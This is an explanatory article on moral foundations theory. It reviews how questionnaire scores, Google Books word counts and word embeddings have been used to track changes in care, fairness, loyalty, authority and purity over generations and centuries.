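# How Fast Moral Priorities Change: Care, Fairness, Loyalty, Authority and Purity Across Generations and Centuries

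## What does it mean for moral weightings to shift?

Moral foundations theory is a social psychology account of why moral judgements are so alike across societies in some ways and so different in others. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set it out in 2004, and Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists have revised it since. According to the theory, people everywhere judge right and wrong through a handful of evolved concerns, called foundations. The original five are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. People and societies differ in their moral weighting, meaning how much each foundation counts when they decide whether something is wrong. For example, two neighbours may both hate cruelty to children but disagree about whether burning a flag is wrong.

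Weightings also differ between periods. How quickly they change matters to historians and pollsters, and it now matters for AI systems too, because they learn values from text that people wrote in a particular period. Any estimate of speed should specify which kind of change it measures, because "moral change" can refer to several different events, and the usual instruments detect some of them better than others.

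### The five foundations

Haidt and Joseph began by searching anthropology, evolutionary psychology and research on other primates for concerns that appear in moral codes around the world and already had an evolutionary explanation. *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) pairs each of the five foundations with a problem that human ancestors faced over a very long time. It also separates what originally triggered each response from what triggers it today.

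| Foundation | Problem | Original triggers | Current triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting and raising children | Distress or need in one's own child | Baby seals, cute cartoon characters |
| Fairness | Gaining from two-way partnerships | Cheating, cooperation, deception | Marital fidelity, broken vending machines |
| Loyalty | Forming coalitions that hold together | A threat or challenge to the group | Sports teams, nations |
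| Authority | Forming useful relationships within a hierarchy | Signs of high and low rank | Bosses, respected professionals |
| Purity | Avoiding infectious disease | Waste, diseased people | Immigration, sexual conduct that people regard as deviant |

The purity row is the least obvious. Human ancestors came down from the trees, lived in larger and denser groups, and ate more meat, some of it scavenged. Each change exposed them to more parasites and infections, so those who felt disgust at likely sources of disease had an advantage. Graham and colleagues argue that the same emotion now underlies moral reactions to matters far removed from spoiled meat, such as sexual conduct.

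*Moral Psychology and the Misunderstanding of Religion* (Haidt, 2007) sorts the five moral foundations into two groups. Care and fairness are the individualizing foundations, which give rise to virtues and practices that protect people from one another and leave them free to pursue their own goals. Loyalty, authority and purity are the binding foundations, which tie people into ordered groups that regulate their members' daily lives and personal habits. Across four studies, *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) found that liberals endorsed care and fairness more than the other three foundations, while conservatives drew on all five more evenly. Weightings therefore vary within a single society even at one point in time.

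### A first draft and five dials

Graham and colleagues call the moral foundations innate, by which they mean "organized in advance of experience". They follow the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who describes nature as writing a first draft of the mind that experience then revises, so innate foundations can still change a great deal. They illustrate the idea with an experiment on young rhesus monkeys that had no fear of snakes. The monkeys became afraid of snakes after watching a single video of an adult monkey reacting with fear to a plastic snake. A video of an adult frightened of plastic flowers had no such effect, which shows that the monkeys were born ready to learn some fears and not others.

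On this view, morals develop in much the same way. Graham and colleagues compare a girl in a traditional Hindu household, who bows to elders, guests and gods from an early age, with a girl in a secular American one. Both start with the same readiness to notice and respond to rank. The Hindu girl grows up to bow automatically when she meets a respected politician, and has the feelings that go with the gesture. The American girl gets none of that practice and is more likely to hold anti-authoritarian values as an adult.

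In his lecture *The moral roots of liberals and conservatives*, Haidt (2008) compared the moral mind to an audio equalizer with five channels, which are the same in every society but set differently. In a conversation with the writer Yascha Mounk, he similarly said that purity practices on a Polynesian island resembled those of the ancient Israelites, which suggested to him a common structure in the human mind, but that Western societies alone have diverged hugely in the last 500 years.

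### Four things that can change

Haidt remarked in the same lecture that the political right may moralize sex more, but that the left moralizes food a lot, through ideas about what a person should touch or take into the body. He offered no data for this aside, but it makes a useful example. If people in a society stopped condemning sex before marriage over sixty years and started condemning processed food and polluted rivers as defilements, would purity have declined there?

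The capacity for purity judgements has not changed. These people still feel disgust, and their children can still learn to treat some acts as degrading. Losing the capacity would mean that no upbringing could teach children such reactions, and would presumably take genetic change over many generations.

Weight, by contrast, is how much defilement counts relative to other considerations, for example whether people will call an act wrong because it is degrading even when it hurts and cheats nobody. In the imagined society, the weight of purity could have fallen, risen or stayed the same. To find out which, a researcher would have to learn how bad the grandchildren think eating "unclean" food is compared with, say, breaking a promise, and whether their grandparents thought sexual misconduct was worse than breaking a promise, and by how much.

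The issues to which people apply purity, which Graham and colleagues call "current triggers", have plainly changed. Haidt gives another example when he observes that academics are very sensitive to sexism, an offence against fairness, but not to sacrilege, an offence against purity. A society could in principle replace all its purity offences and still give purity the same weight as before.

Finally, people may mention a concern more or less often. This is its salience, which can rise or fall independently of its weight. Words like "chaste" might become rarer in books because readers no longer care about chastity, or because they agree about it so completely that nobody argues. Salience gets a lot of attention because questionnaires about the foundations are fairly recent, as Mohammad Atari and Haidt point out in *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*,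 an essay for the survey's UK team. For earlier periods, researchers have to work from old texts, with tools such as the Moral Foundations Dictionary, a set of word lists for the foundations.

### How researchers measure a weight

The standard tool for measuring living people's moral weightings is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which exists in two versions. Graham and other psychologists published the original, MFQ-1, in 2011. It has 30 items. In one half, respondents rate how relevant considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, such as whether some people were treated differently from others (a fairness item), from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). In the other half, they rate from 0 to 5 how much they agree with moral statements, such as that people should not do disgusting things, even when no one is harmed.

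Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) replaced the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire with MFQ-2 in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, and describes populations whose psychology is unusual by world standards.) They dropped the relevance half, which had lowered the scales' reliability and confused some researchers. They also split fairness into equality, meaning equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality, meaning reward according to merit or contribution. They tested 116 candidate statements in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, then settled on 36 after surveying 3,902 people in 19 other countries. Each of the six foundations has six statements. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well), and their score for a foundation is the average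 of its six ratings. One purity statement expresses admiration for people who wait until marriage to have sex.

Three of the six purity statements in the MFQ-2 concern sexual conduct. The others concern treating the body as sacred, foul language, and natural as opposed to synthetic medicines. None mentions food or the environment. Suppose a grandmother answers 5 to each of the sexual statements and 3 to the rest, so her average is 4.0. Her granddaughter answers 2 to the sexual statements, 5 to the sacred body and natural medicines, and 3 to foul language, so her average is 3.2. The granddaughter may care about purity as much as her grandmother did, but her score is 0.8 points lower. Results from Atari and colleagues offer some support for this concern. The chastity statement had a loading of 0.84 on the purity factor, meaning that answers to it very closely tracked what the purity statements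 have in common, while the natural medicines statement had a loading of only 0.25. A fall in MFQ-2 purity scores between generations could therefore reflect a change in which issues people associate with purity as easily as a lower weight on purity itself.

Researchers judge whether 0.8 points is a lot by comparing it with the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of scores within a population. The SD for purity averaged about 0.8 in the 19 countries, so the two women are roughly one SD apart. If scores follow a bell curve and a whole population drops by one SD, its average member scores below about 84 per cent of the earlier population. With a drop of 0.2 SD, the figure is 58 per cent, a shift few people would notice in daily life. For comparison, Egypt averaged 4.19 on purity and New Zealand 2.58, a gap of nearly two SDs, though the two countries were less than 0.8 SD apart on care.

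A moral weighting also depends on how a value scores relative to others. Japan and New Zealand had almost the same purity score, 2.63 and 2.58, but Japanese respondents gave low scores for all the values, including 3.03 for care against New Zealand's 3.84. Purity is therefore much higher relative to care in Japan, where it trails by 0.4 points, than in New Zealand, where it trails by about 1.3. Researchers studying change must also choose between raw and relative scores, which can lead to different conclusions.

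### Are the foundations real, and do the scores compare?

Some psychologists reject the idea of several moral foundations. Lawrence Kohlberg traced all of morality to justice, and Kurt Gray traces it to harm. Others accept several foundations but list different ones. Oliver Curry and colleagues have seven, none of them purity, and other candidates include liberty, honour and ownership. Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026), in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, plan to test whether loyalty to one's group and loyalty to one's country are distinct, as recent findings suggest. Graham and colleagues never treated their own list as final. They wrote that the true number might be 74, 122, 27 or only five, but that there had to be more than one.

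The dispute affects how to interpret a trend. If Gray is right, a fall in purity scores would mean that beliefs about harm had changed, so that people stop condemning premarital sex because they no longer think it hurts anyone. On the pluralist reading, they may agree with their grandparents about its consequences but care less about defilement.

The grouping into individualizing and binding foundations is a doubtful summary for much of the world. Atari and colleagues looked at which foundations go together in people's answers. In the United States, care and equality formed one cluster and the other four foundations formed a second. Among the 19 other countries, only Ireland and New Zealand had that pattern. Peru had two clusters of a different make-up, and the remaining 16 had just one.

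Comparing scores between countries is harder still, because people with the same convictions may answer the same statement differently. MFQ-1 did poorly, with Musa and colleagues citing reliabilities from 0.24 for loyalty to 0.69 for fairness, all below the usual minimum of 0.70. One research team tested its short form in 27 countries and concluded that the scores were not comparable, although another team reached the opposite conclusion. MFQ-2 is clearly better, with reliabilities between 0.73 and 0.95. Five of its six scales also passed a test of comparability that allows up to 25 per cent of the relevant statistical parameters to differ between countries. Purity failed because 39.5 per cent of one type of parameter differed, so the gap between Egypt and New Zealand should be interpreted with some caution. The same problem could arise between generations, since "chastity" may mean something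 different to someone born in 2000 than to someone born in 1930.

### Ageing, period and cohort effects

Suppose the measurement is sound and a 2020 survey finds that 80-year-olds score 0.6 SD higher on purity than 50-year-olds. The gap might be an ageing effect, a change that comes with growing older, whatever the year of birth. Or it might be a cohort effect, a lasting difference between people born at different times. Perhaps those who grew up after the contraceptive pill never learned the older rules about sex. A period effect, such as that of a war or an epidemic, affects everyone at the same time.

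If ageing explains the whole gap between age groups, today's 50-year-olds will come to resemble today's 80-year-olds, and the population's average will hardly move unless its mix of ages changes. If the gap is a cohort effect, the average will fall as older generations die. Period effects can move the average within a few years, and they can reverse.

The table gives the ages of three birth cohorts in three surveys.

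| Year of birth | Age in 1990 | Age in 2005 | Age in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 50 | 65 | 80 |
| 1955 | 35 | 50 | 65 |
| 1970 | 20 | 35 | 50 |

A single survey, such as the 2020 column, cannot separate the effects of ageing and cohort, because the oldest people are also the earliest born. It cannot show a period effect either, because everyone answered in the same year. Following one cohort along its row mixes ageing with period, because the people grow older as the times change. Comparing the 50-year-olds on the diagonal holds age constant but mixes period with cohort.

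Even the full table leaves a gap, because the year of a survey always equals a person's year of birth plus their age: period = cohort + age. Suppose each cohort keeps the same score in all three surveys, with those born in 1940 at 0.6 SD, those born in 1955 at 0.3 and those born in 1970 at zero. The obvious reading is a pure cohort effect, in which nobody changes and each later year of birth lowers the score by 0.02 SD. But perhaps ageing raises everyone's score by 0.02 SD a year while the changing times lower it by 0.02 SD a year, and the two cancel out in every individual. Both accounts predict the same nine scores, since

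0.02 × age − 0.02 × period = −0.02 × cohort.

More generally, an analyst can add any amount to both the yearly ageing effect and the yearly cohort effect, and subtract the same amount from the yearly period effect, without changing any predicted score. A larger sample therefore does not help separate the three effects.

Repeated surveys can still reveal departures from a steady trend. If scores jump at every age between two surveys but are flat before and after, a period effect is the natural explanation. To divide a steady trend into age, period and cohort effects, researchers need an assumption from outside the data, for instance that ageing has no effect on purity scores after age 30, and their conclusion depends on that assumption being right.

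## What do word counts in a century of books show?

Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019), in *Twentieth century morality*, counted moral words in English-language books for every year from 1900 to 2007. They found that purity words became much rarer until about 1980 and then recovered, while loyalty words became steadily more common. Authority and care words followed more complicated trends. These counts measure how prominent a moral concern was in books, not how much weight people gave it. Researchers who counted different words or used different calculations have found some conflicting trends.

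### The dictionary

Wheeler and colleagues took their words from the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which Graham, Haidt and Nosek introduced in 2009. Six researchers drew up its lists by writing down associations, synonyms and antonyms for each foundation. They then deleted words only distantly related to the foundation and words whose main meaning is not moral, such as "just".

Each foundation has a list of "virtue" words for conduct that upholds it and a list of "vice" words for conduct that violates it. The vice words for authority include "defy", "dissent" and "rebel". These words add the same amount to the authority count whether an author admires rebels or condemns them.

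Wheeler and colleagues removed 20 of the dictionary's 295 foundation terms because they appeared under more than one foundation. That left each foundation with between 39 terms (loyalty) and 80 (purity). They also used a list of 41 general moral words, such as "good", "evil" and "wrong". Twelve of these were already on a foundation's list, so the total was 304 different terms.

### From word counts to an index

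The counts came from the Google Books Ngram Viewer, which gives a word's share of all the words in Google's scanned books for each year of publication. The English collection held about half a trillion words, mostly from books in university libraries. About half the dictionary's terms are stems, such as "rebel*", which covers "rebels" and "rebellion". The Viewer cannot search for stems, so Wheeler and colleagues added up the three most common whole words for each stem. They smoothed the figures by averaging each year with the three years on either side.

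Some moral words are hundreds of times more common than others, so a simple total would mostly reflect the common ones. To avoid this, Wheeler and colleagues gave each term a score of 100 in its peak year and expressed every other year as a percentage of that peak. They then averaged the scores of all the terms on a list.

Suppose the purity list had only two words, both invented: "snowly", meaning spotless, and "grubsome", meaning defiled.

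| | 1900 | 1950 | 1980 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Snowly", uses per million words | 200 | 120 | 100 | 110 |
| "Grubsome", uses per million words | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| "Snowly", scaled | 100 | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| "Grubsome", scaled | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Purity index | 75 | 42.5 | 37.5 | 77.5 |

The index is slightly higher in 2007 than in 1900, even though total use of the two words fell by 44 per cent, from 202 per million to 114. The rare word doubled in frequency, which offset the common word's loss of almost half, because the index weights all words equally. The advantage of equal weighting is that no single word can dominate. A rise of 10 points means that the average word on the list gained 10 per cent of its own peak frequency.

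### How each foundation moved

Wheeler and colleagues use the older labels "harm" for care and "ingroup" for loyalty. In the table, a correlation of 1 with year would mean a straight-line rise, and −1 a straight-line fall. Consistency is the correlation between two random halves of a word list.

| Word list | Course from 1900 to 2007 | Correlation with year | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | Steep fall to about 1980, then a rebound | −0.88 | 0.99 |
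| Loyalty | Fairly steady rise | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Authority | Fall to about 1950, climb to a peak in the late 1960s, then another fall | −0.37 | 0.93 |
| Care | Gentle fall to about 1960, with bumps around both world wars, then a steep rise from about 1980 | −0.06 | 0.90 |
| Fairness | Fairly flat, with a decline from the late 1970s | 0.24 | −0.82 |
| General moral words | Steep fall to about 1980, then an equally steep rise | −0.92 | 0.99 |

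The correlation for care is close to zero because the fall and the later rise cancel out. A straight line explains less than 1 per cent of the variation in the care index, and a curve with one bend explains another 74 per cent.

A correlation gives the direction of a trend but not its speed. The slope of the best-fitting line is the correlation multiplied by the SD of the index and divided by the SD of the years. The purity index had an SD of 8.71 points, and the years from 1900 to 2007 have an SD of about 31, so purity fell by 0.88 × 8.71 ÷ 31, or roughly 0.25 points a year. This is 2.5 points a decade, including the rebound. Loyalty rose by about 2.3 points a decade. These index SDs measure variation between years, while the SDs in questionnaire research measure differences between people, so one can't be converted directly into the other.

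The result for fairness is unusable because the words on the fairness list didn't move together. When Wheeler and colleagues split the list at random, one half tended to rise when the other fell, whereas the two halves of the purity list rose and fell together almost perfectly. Fairness had the flattest line of all, with an SD of only 1.63 points, but opposite trends average out to a flat line, so this doesn't show that books paid constant attention to fairness. Use of vice words such as "unfair", "unjust" and "unequal" rose steeply from about 1955 to 1970 and then dropped sharply, and the virtue words followed them only loosely.

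Wheeler and colleagues had planned to test a popular account of the century, which the historian Eric Hobsbawm summed up as "the triumph of the individual over society". If it were right, the individualizing foundations (care and fairness) should have risen while the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity) fell. They dropped the test because the foundations within each group did not move together. Loyalty rose as purity fell, with a correlation of −0.89 between them, though both are binding foundations. Care had a correlation of −0.64 with fairness, the other individualizing foundation, and 0.37 with purity. Only the fall in purity before 1980 and the rise in care after it fit the popular account. Wheeler and colleagues add that the two groupings may still describe well how individuals differ at any one time.

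They also propose, very tentatively, dividing the century into five periods: liberalization before the First World War, an interruption during the wars and the Depression, a crisis of authority up to 1968, a second liberalization up to about 1980, and "re-moralization" since then. The last period rests partly on the claim that both individualizing foundations, care and fairness, kept rising after 1980, which is hard to reconcile with their plotted line for fairness.

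### Rebels, families and foreigners

Looking at the individual words changes the meaning of some of these trends. Authority's peak in the late 1960s was especially marked for the vice words, such as "disobey", "dissent" and "rebel". Those were years of protest, so there was a lot of disobedience to write about. The peak may therefore have come when respect for authority was weakening, and the fall during the 1970s may mean that the argument had died down, whichever side had won. Wheeler and colleagues recognise this when they call the period a crisis of authority. But in an article for The Conversation, a news site where academics write for the public, they went further, stating that respecting authority has become less important since the start of the twentieth century and that care and compassion matter more to people now than in the 1980s. Both statements may be true, but they are about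 how much weight people give these values, which word counts cannot establish.

Loyalty has a similar problem. Its virtue words include "family", "group" and "nation", and its vice words include "foreign" and stems for "enemy", "immigrant" and "terrorist". The virtue words rose steeply until about 1970 and then slipped back, while the vice words were flat or falling until the mid-1960s and then rose steeply. The smooth upward line combines these two trends, and both could have happened without anyone becoming more loyal. "Group" is also an everyday word in research, as in "control group" and "age group". *Using the Google Books Ngram Corpus to Study Social Evolution* (Solovyev, 2024) cites a finding that "family" became more frequent while divorces were increasing. People may write more about families when they worry about them.

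Words can also change their meaning, and Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon*, criticise Wheeler and colleagues for assuming that they didn't. Two hundred years ago, "discrimination" usually meant telling things apart, such as different kinds of fruit. It now usually means treating people unjustly. A modern dictionary would count both uses as moral. It would also miss moral words that were common in 1900 but that psychologists in 2009 would not think of, which could make earlier books seem to contain less moral language than they did. If so, the true fall in purity words may have been even larger.

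Even among living people, the use of moral words is not consistently related to moral concerns. *MFTCXplain* (2025) describes earlier research that compared people's use of words from a moral dictionary with their answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The two were related for some foundations but not others, and the strength of the relationship varied. Wang and Inbar point to a similar problem in research on political texts, where the link between ideology and moral language depended on which dictionary the researchers used.

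### Which books did Google scan?

Google's collection is a poor guide to what people were reading. *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus* (Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds, 2015) compares it to a library with one copy of each book, where a bestseller counts no more than an unread monograph. Prolific authors therefore have a large influence. Upton Sinclair published 11 novels about a character called Lanny Budd between 1940 and 1953, and in the fiction part of the collection "Lanny" was more frequent than "Hitler" for most of the Second World War.

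A more serious problem for studies of moral change is that scientific and medical texts made up a growing share of the collection during the twentieth century. One sign is that capitalized "Figure", as in a diagram's caption, became more common than "figure" in the 1960s. Pechenick and colleagues concluded that, of the English collections they examined, only the 2012 version of English Fiction was largely free of this problem. They advised researchers to use it or correct for the bias. Wheeler and colleagues used the general 2012 collection.

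Wheeler and colleagues reply that scientific writing is relatively neutral, so more of it should have made moral words rarer, yet some kinds of moral language became more common. This is a fair defence of the increase in care words after 1980, but a much weaker defence of the fall in purity words, which we would expect if the collection came to include more chemistry and fewer sermons. It doesn't help with loyalty either, because scientists and social scientists often write "group" and "family". The two strongest trends before 1980 are therefore the two that a change in the mix of books could most easily produce.

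Solovyev defends the collection because Google responded to critics by improving its data in later versions, but better scanning and more accurate publication dates do not change the balance between novels and journals. A simple check is to see whether a trend also appears in fiction, as some researchers have done for other topics. *The rise and fall of rationality in language* reports that words connected with reasoning and with intuition followed the same trends in fiction and in the *New York Times* as in the wider collection. Another option is to use the Corpus of Historical American English, which has only about 400 million words but balances genres in every decade.

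The mix of countries also changed. American publishing grew in influence relative to British publishing over the century, and Wheeler and colleagues did not know how many books came from each country. Suppose British books use purity words 200 times per million words and American books 100 times. If the British share of the collection drops from 50 to 20 per cent, the combined frequency falls by a fifth, from 150 to 120, even if usage in each country stays the same.

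Timing is also uncertain. Books take years to write and publish, and some research suggests that they can lag behind events by up to a decade. Wheeler and colleagues suggest that the rebound in moral language from about 1980 might reflect a revival of social conservatism under Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan. But Thatcher took office in 1979 and Reagan in 1981, so many of the books published in 1980 were written before either took office. Smoothing explains some of this mismatch, since the figure for 1980 averages the years 1977 to 1983. If the turning point is real, though, its causes probably lie in the 1970s.

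### Virtue words and the rise of the individual

Kesebir and Kesebir (2012) found a decline in moral language before Wheeler and colleagues did. In *The cultural salience of moral character and virtue declined in twentieth century America*, they expected growing individualism to make such language rarer in American books. They found that general terms such as "virtue", "decency" and "conscience" had declined. They also tested 50 words for particular virtues, including "honesty", "patience" and "compassion", and found that 74 per cent had declined significantly.

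Michael Prinzing, who researches character education, repeated the analysis with the same 50 words and American books from 1800 to 2022. He found that use of the average virtue word fell steeply during the nineteenth century, by around 23 uses per million words. Use held roughly steady from about 1920, and there was no significant trend over the twentieth century as a whole. Since 2000 the words have become more common again, as fast as they declined in the nineteenth century.

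Kesebir and Kesebir found that most of the words declined, while Prinzing found no overall trend, because the two studies weighted words differently. Kesebir and Kesebir tested each word separately, so a rare word like "humbleness" counted as much as a common one like "love". Prinzing estimated the average change in the words' frequencies, so a modest rise in a few very common words could offset losses in dozens of rare ones. Both analyses are reasonable, but they measure different things, and the claim that America gradually lost its vocabulary of virtue during the twentieth century depends on which one a reader prefers. The recovery looks more secure because two studies using different word lists both found it. Prinzing dates its start to the 1990s, and Wheeler and colleagues date it to about 1980.

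Greenfield (2013), in *The Changing Psychology of Culture From 1800 Through 2000*, studied individualism directly. Her theory is that village life favours duty, obedience and belonging, while city life favours choice, possessions and a sense of oneself as unique. The urban share of the American population rose from about 6 per cent in 1800 to 79 per cent in 2000, so she predicted that words for the village values would become less common over those two centuries and words for the city values more common. She tested this on about 1.16 million American books.

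Word use changed as Greenfield predicted. "Choose" overtook "obliged" around 1930. "Get" rose from about 10 uses per 100,000 words to about 40, and permanently overtook "give" in the 1970s. "Duty" fell to less than a third of its 1800 level, while "decision" increased fivefold. "Obedience", "authority", "belong" and "pray" all declined, while "individual", "self", "unique" and "child" became more common. Greenfield repeated the test with a synonym for each word and with about 350,000 British books, and found the same pattern.

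The results are consistent, but she chose a few words to fit a theory, and some are ambiguous. "Get" has dozens of uses unrelated to acquiring things, such as "get up" and "get married", and it may have spread because prose became less formal. Almost anything that rose steadily for two centuries will correlate with urbanization. Evidence from behaviour is therefore useful. The Association for Psychological Science's *Increasing Individualism in US Linked with Rise of White-Collar Jobs* describes research that found the same shift in words since the 1860s, along with smaller families, fewer households with several generations and more unusual baby names.

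Greenfield's results seem to contradict the rise in loyalty words, since "belong" and "join" declined in her data. People may have come to write less about belonging and more about groups as objects of study or argument. The two studies are closer on authority. The long decline Greenfield found is compatible with the surge around the 1960s, because she was looking for trends over two centuries and set aside temporary reversals.

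### A newer dictionary gives the opposite trend

Hart, Chiu and Epstein (2024), in *The impact of terrorist attacks on cultural values as expressed in books*, used a later edition of the book collection, which runs to 2019, and a revised dictionary. Each of the dictionary's lists of virtues or vices has 115 to 388 words and phrases, including "bow down" and "brothers in arms". Hart and colleagues found that moral language generally became more common during the twentieth century in American, British and Spanish-language books. They also report that virtue phrases for authority were far less common in American books in the 1970s than in the twenty-first century, whereas Wheeler and colleagues found that authority words declined after the late 1960s.

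The new dictionary could account for some of the disagreement, but much of it may come from a correction that Hart and colleagues adopted from *Guideline for improving the reliability of Google Ngram studies* (Younes and Reips, 2019). Younes and Reips had noticed that even neutral words change in frequency over time. "The" became about a fifth less common in English books over the century. They therefore recommended measuring other words against very common ones, in two steps.

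1. Convert each word's frequencies to z-scores. A z-score is the number of SDs by which a year's figure lies above or below the word's own average.
2. Average the z-scores of the words of interest, and subtract the z-scores of common words such as "the" and "of".

Z-scores remove the size of a change. If "the" steadily loses 20 per cent of its frequency and another word steadily loses 60 per cent, both have z-scores that run from about +1.7 to −1.7. Subtracting one from the other gives zero in every year, which hides the larger decline. Dividing the other word's frequency by that of "the" would instead show a fall of 50 per cent. Subtracting z-scores can even reverse a trend. If the average z-score for a list of moral words drops from +1 to −1 while that for common words drops from +1.7 to −1.7, the corrected score rises from −0.7 to +0.7.

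The correction also adds the same trend to every moral list, which may be why the lists moved together so closely. In American books since 1960, virtue phrases for authority and loyalty correlated at 0.99. In the data from Wheeler and colleagues, which cover a longer period, authority and loyalty correlated at −0.28.

Younes and Reips show how much such choices can matter by tracking 20 religious words in Italian books. The words became less frequent over the century when they added up the raw frequencies (a correlation with year of −0.64) and more frequent when they applied their correction (0.51). After they added synonyms and more common forms of the words, there was no significant trend. English religious words, such as "altar", "prayer" and "sermon", declined whichever method they used, and also declined in fiction. The English result is some of the best support for the fall in purity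 words before 1980, because religious words overlap with purity words and the decline does not depend on the growth of scientific publishing.

Hart and colleagues mainly set out to study the effect of the attacks of 11 September 2001. They used the trends from 1960 to 2001, together with income per head, to predict how moral language would have developed without the attacks, and compared the prediction with books from 2002 to 2019. They expected American authors to write less about order and solidarity and more about disorder and betrayal. Three of these four expectations held. Virtue phrases for authority scored 1.43 against a predicted 2.15, and those for loyalty 1.53 against 2.04. Vice phrases for loyalty, such as "traitor" and "infidel", scored 2.17 against 1.62. The exception was vice phrases for authority, which were almost exactly as common as the model predicted.

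If terrorism was the cause, a single event can change a foundation's salience within a few years and keep it changed for more than a decade. But the full results make that explanation less convincing. The largest shortfall in American books was in virtue phrases for fairness, at 1.16 against a predicted 2.28, and Hart and colleagues had no hypothesis about fairness. Seven of the ten American lists were significantly below their predictions, which looks more like a general slowdown in moral vocabulary than a response to an attack. In Spanish-language books, all ten lists were above their predictions. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the collection may have contributed.

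### Two centuries in several languages

In *On the Post-Enlightenment Evolution of Moral Universalism* (2024), the economist Michael Jetter tested the idea, which the philosopher Peter Singer made famous, that people's circle of moral concern has been expanding. He had the original dictionary translated into French, Spanish, German and Italian, and applied it to about 15 million books dating back to 1800, including separate American and British collections. He combined care and fairness words as "universal" language and loyalty and authority words as "communal" language, and left out purity. He added up actual word frequencies, so common words dominate his totals.

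Universal language declined in all six collections. In American books it fell by about 15 per cent, from 0.39 per cent of all words in the first decade of the nineteenth century to 0.33 per cent in the last decade of the twentieth. Communal language in American books rose from 0.65 to 0.72 per cent. It also rose by 16 per cent in British books, 20 per cent in French and 23 per cent in Spanish, and was roughly flat in German and Italian. Universal language also declined relative to communal language in English fiction, so scientific publishing cannot be the whole explanation. The abstract of the published paper, which appears in New Savanna's *On the post-Enlightenment evolution of moral universalism* (2025), reports the same decline in universal language in Chinese, Russian and Hebrew books. Those results need more caution for the early years, since Google has only 84 Hebrew books and 248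 Chinese ones from 1800 to 1819.

Jetter's findings are the opposite of what we would expect if morality had simply shifted from binding to individualizing. They fit Wheeler and colleagues' results quite well, because loyalty words rose in both studies, and Jetter also found that universal language began to recover in four of the six collections in the second half of the twentieth century. Figueredo, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues (2022) came to the opposite conclusion about Britain. They combined words from the moral foundations questionnaires into a single measure, found that individualizing language had gained on binding language between 1800 and 1999, and offered a genetic explanation. Both studies used Google Books, so the conflict must come from which words they chose and how they combined them. Results may also differ between languages. The commentator Stephen Downes describes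 a study of 5.2 million books published since 1500 in which the patterns for the foundations varied strongly across four languages.

Jetter compares these changes with the difference between two presidential inaugural addresses. Universal language made up 1.27 per cent of Barack Obama's address in 2013 and 1.03 per cent of Donald Trump's in 2017. That 19 per cent difference is larger than the change in American books across two centuries.

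## What do newspapers, speeches and changing word associations add?

Word counts can show that authors mentioned a subject more or less often, but not whether they changed their minds about it. Suppose an American novel from 1930 and another from 2000 both mention cigarettes 50 times, the older one as a sign of glamour and the newer one as a shameful habit. Both novels would have the same count. Researchers have developed methods that measure which words appear near a subject, and have applied them to books, newspapers and political speeches. They have found that particular practices and people can gain or lose moral meaning quickly, sometimes within months. These findings mostly concern what people judge to be moral, not how much weight they give each moral foundation.

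### Measuring how people use a word

A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers computed from the words that appear near it. Words that people use in similar ways get similar numbers. Researchers can track changes in how a word is used by computing separate embeddings from the books of each decade. The Psychonomic Society's *Archaeology of the mind*, an article on this kind of research, gives the example of "gay". The word became rarer until the 1980s and then rapidly more common. The words closest to it also changed, from words for joy, colour and flowers to words for political movements, human rights and sexuality by 2000, which a graph of its frequency would not show.

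In 2019 Jing Yi Xie and colleagues used embeddings to measure moral meaning by answering three questions about a word. Ramezani, Zhu and colleagues built on this method in *An unsupervised framework for tracing textual sources of moral change* (2021).

1. Is it morally relevant? The method averages the embeddings of all the words in the Moral Foundations Dictionary to find a "moral" centre on the map, and does the same with neutral words to find a "neutral" centre. It then measures the word's distance from each.
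2. If the word is relevant, is it good or bad? The method compares its distances from the average virtue word and the average vice word.
3. Which foundation does it fall under? Each foundation has one centre for its virtues and one for its vices, and the method looks for the nearest on the side chosen in step 2.

The distances become a probability through the formula

P(moral) = e^(−distance to moral centre) ÷ (e^(−distance to moral centre) + e^(−distance to neutral centre)).

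The table applies it to "slavery", with invented distances.

| Distance from "slavery" to the centre of | Earlier decade | Later decade |
|---|---|---|
| Moral words | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Neutral words | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Virtue words | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Vice words | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The probability that slavery is a moral matter rises from 0.52 to 0.60. The same formula, applied to the virtue and vice centres, gives a rise from 0.50 to 0.57 in the probability that slavery is a vice. If the nearest vice words were "cruel" and "suffer", the method would assign slavery to the care foundation. Xie and colleagues did find that historical texts increasingly presented slavery as morally wrong.

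The moral and neutral centres stay fixed at their positions in the 1990s. A score for 1820 therefore measures how closely a word's use in 1820 resembled what English speakers now consider moral. If people in 1820 condemned something in words that have since lost their moral meaning, the method could classify it as neutral.

Ramezani and colleagues tested the method on 21,482 tweets that human annotators had already labelled, covering six topics including Black Lives Matter and Hurricane Sandy. They compared the method's scores with the annotators' labels for 53 frequently mentioned subjects, such as people and organisations. The scores and labels agreed well on whether a subject was portrayed positively or negatively (a correlation of 0.81), but less well on whether it was morally relevant at all (0.31). For individual foundations, the correlation ranged from 0.63 for the virtues of loyalty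 to 0.06 for the vices of care. The method is therefore least dependable for measuring how much of a change belongs to each foundation, which is what matters most for moral weightings.

### How English acquired its moral words

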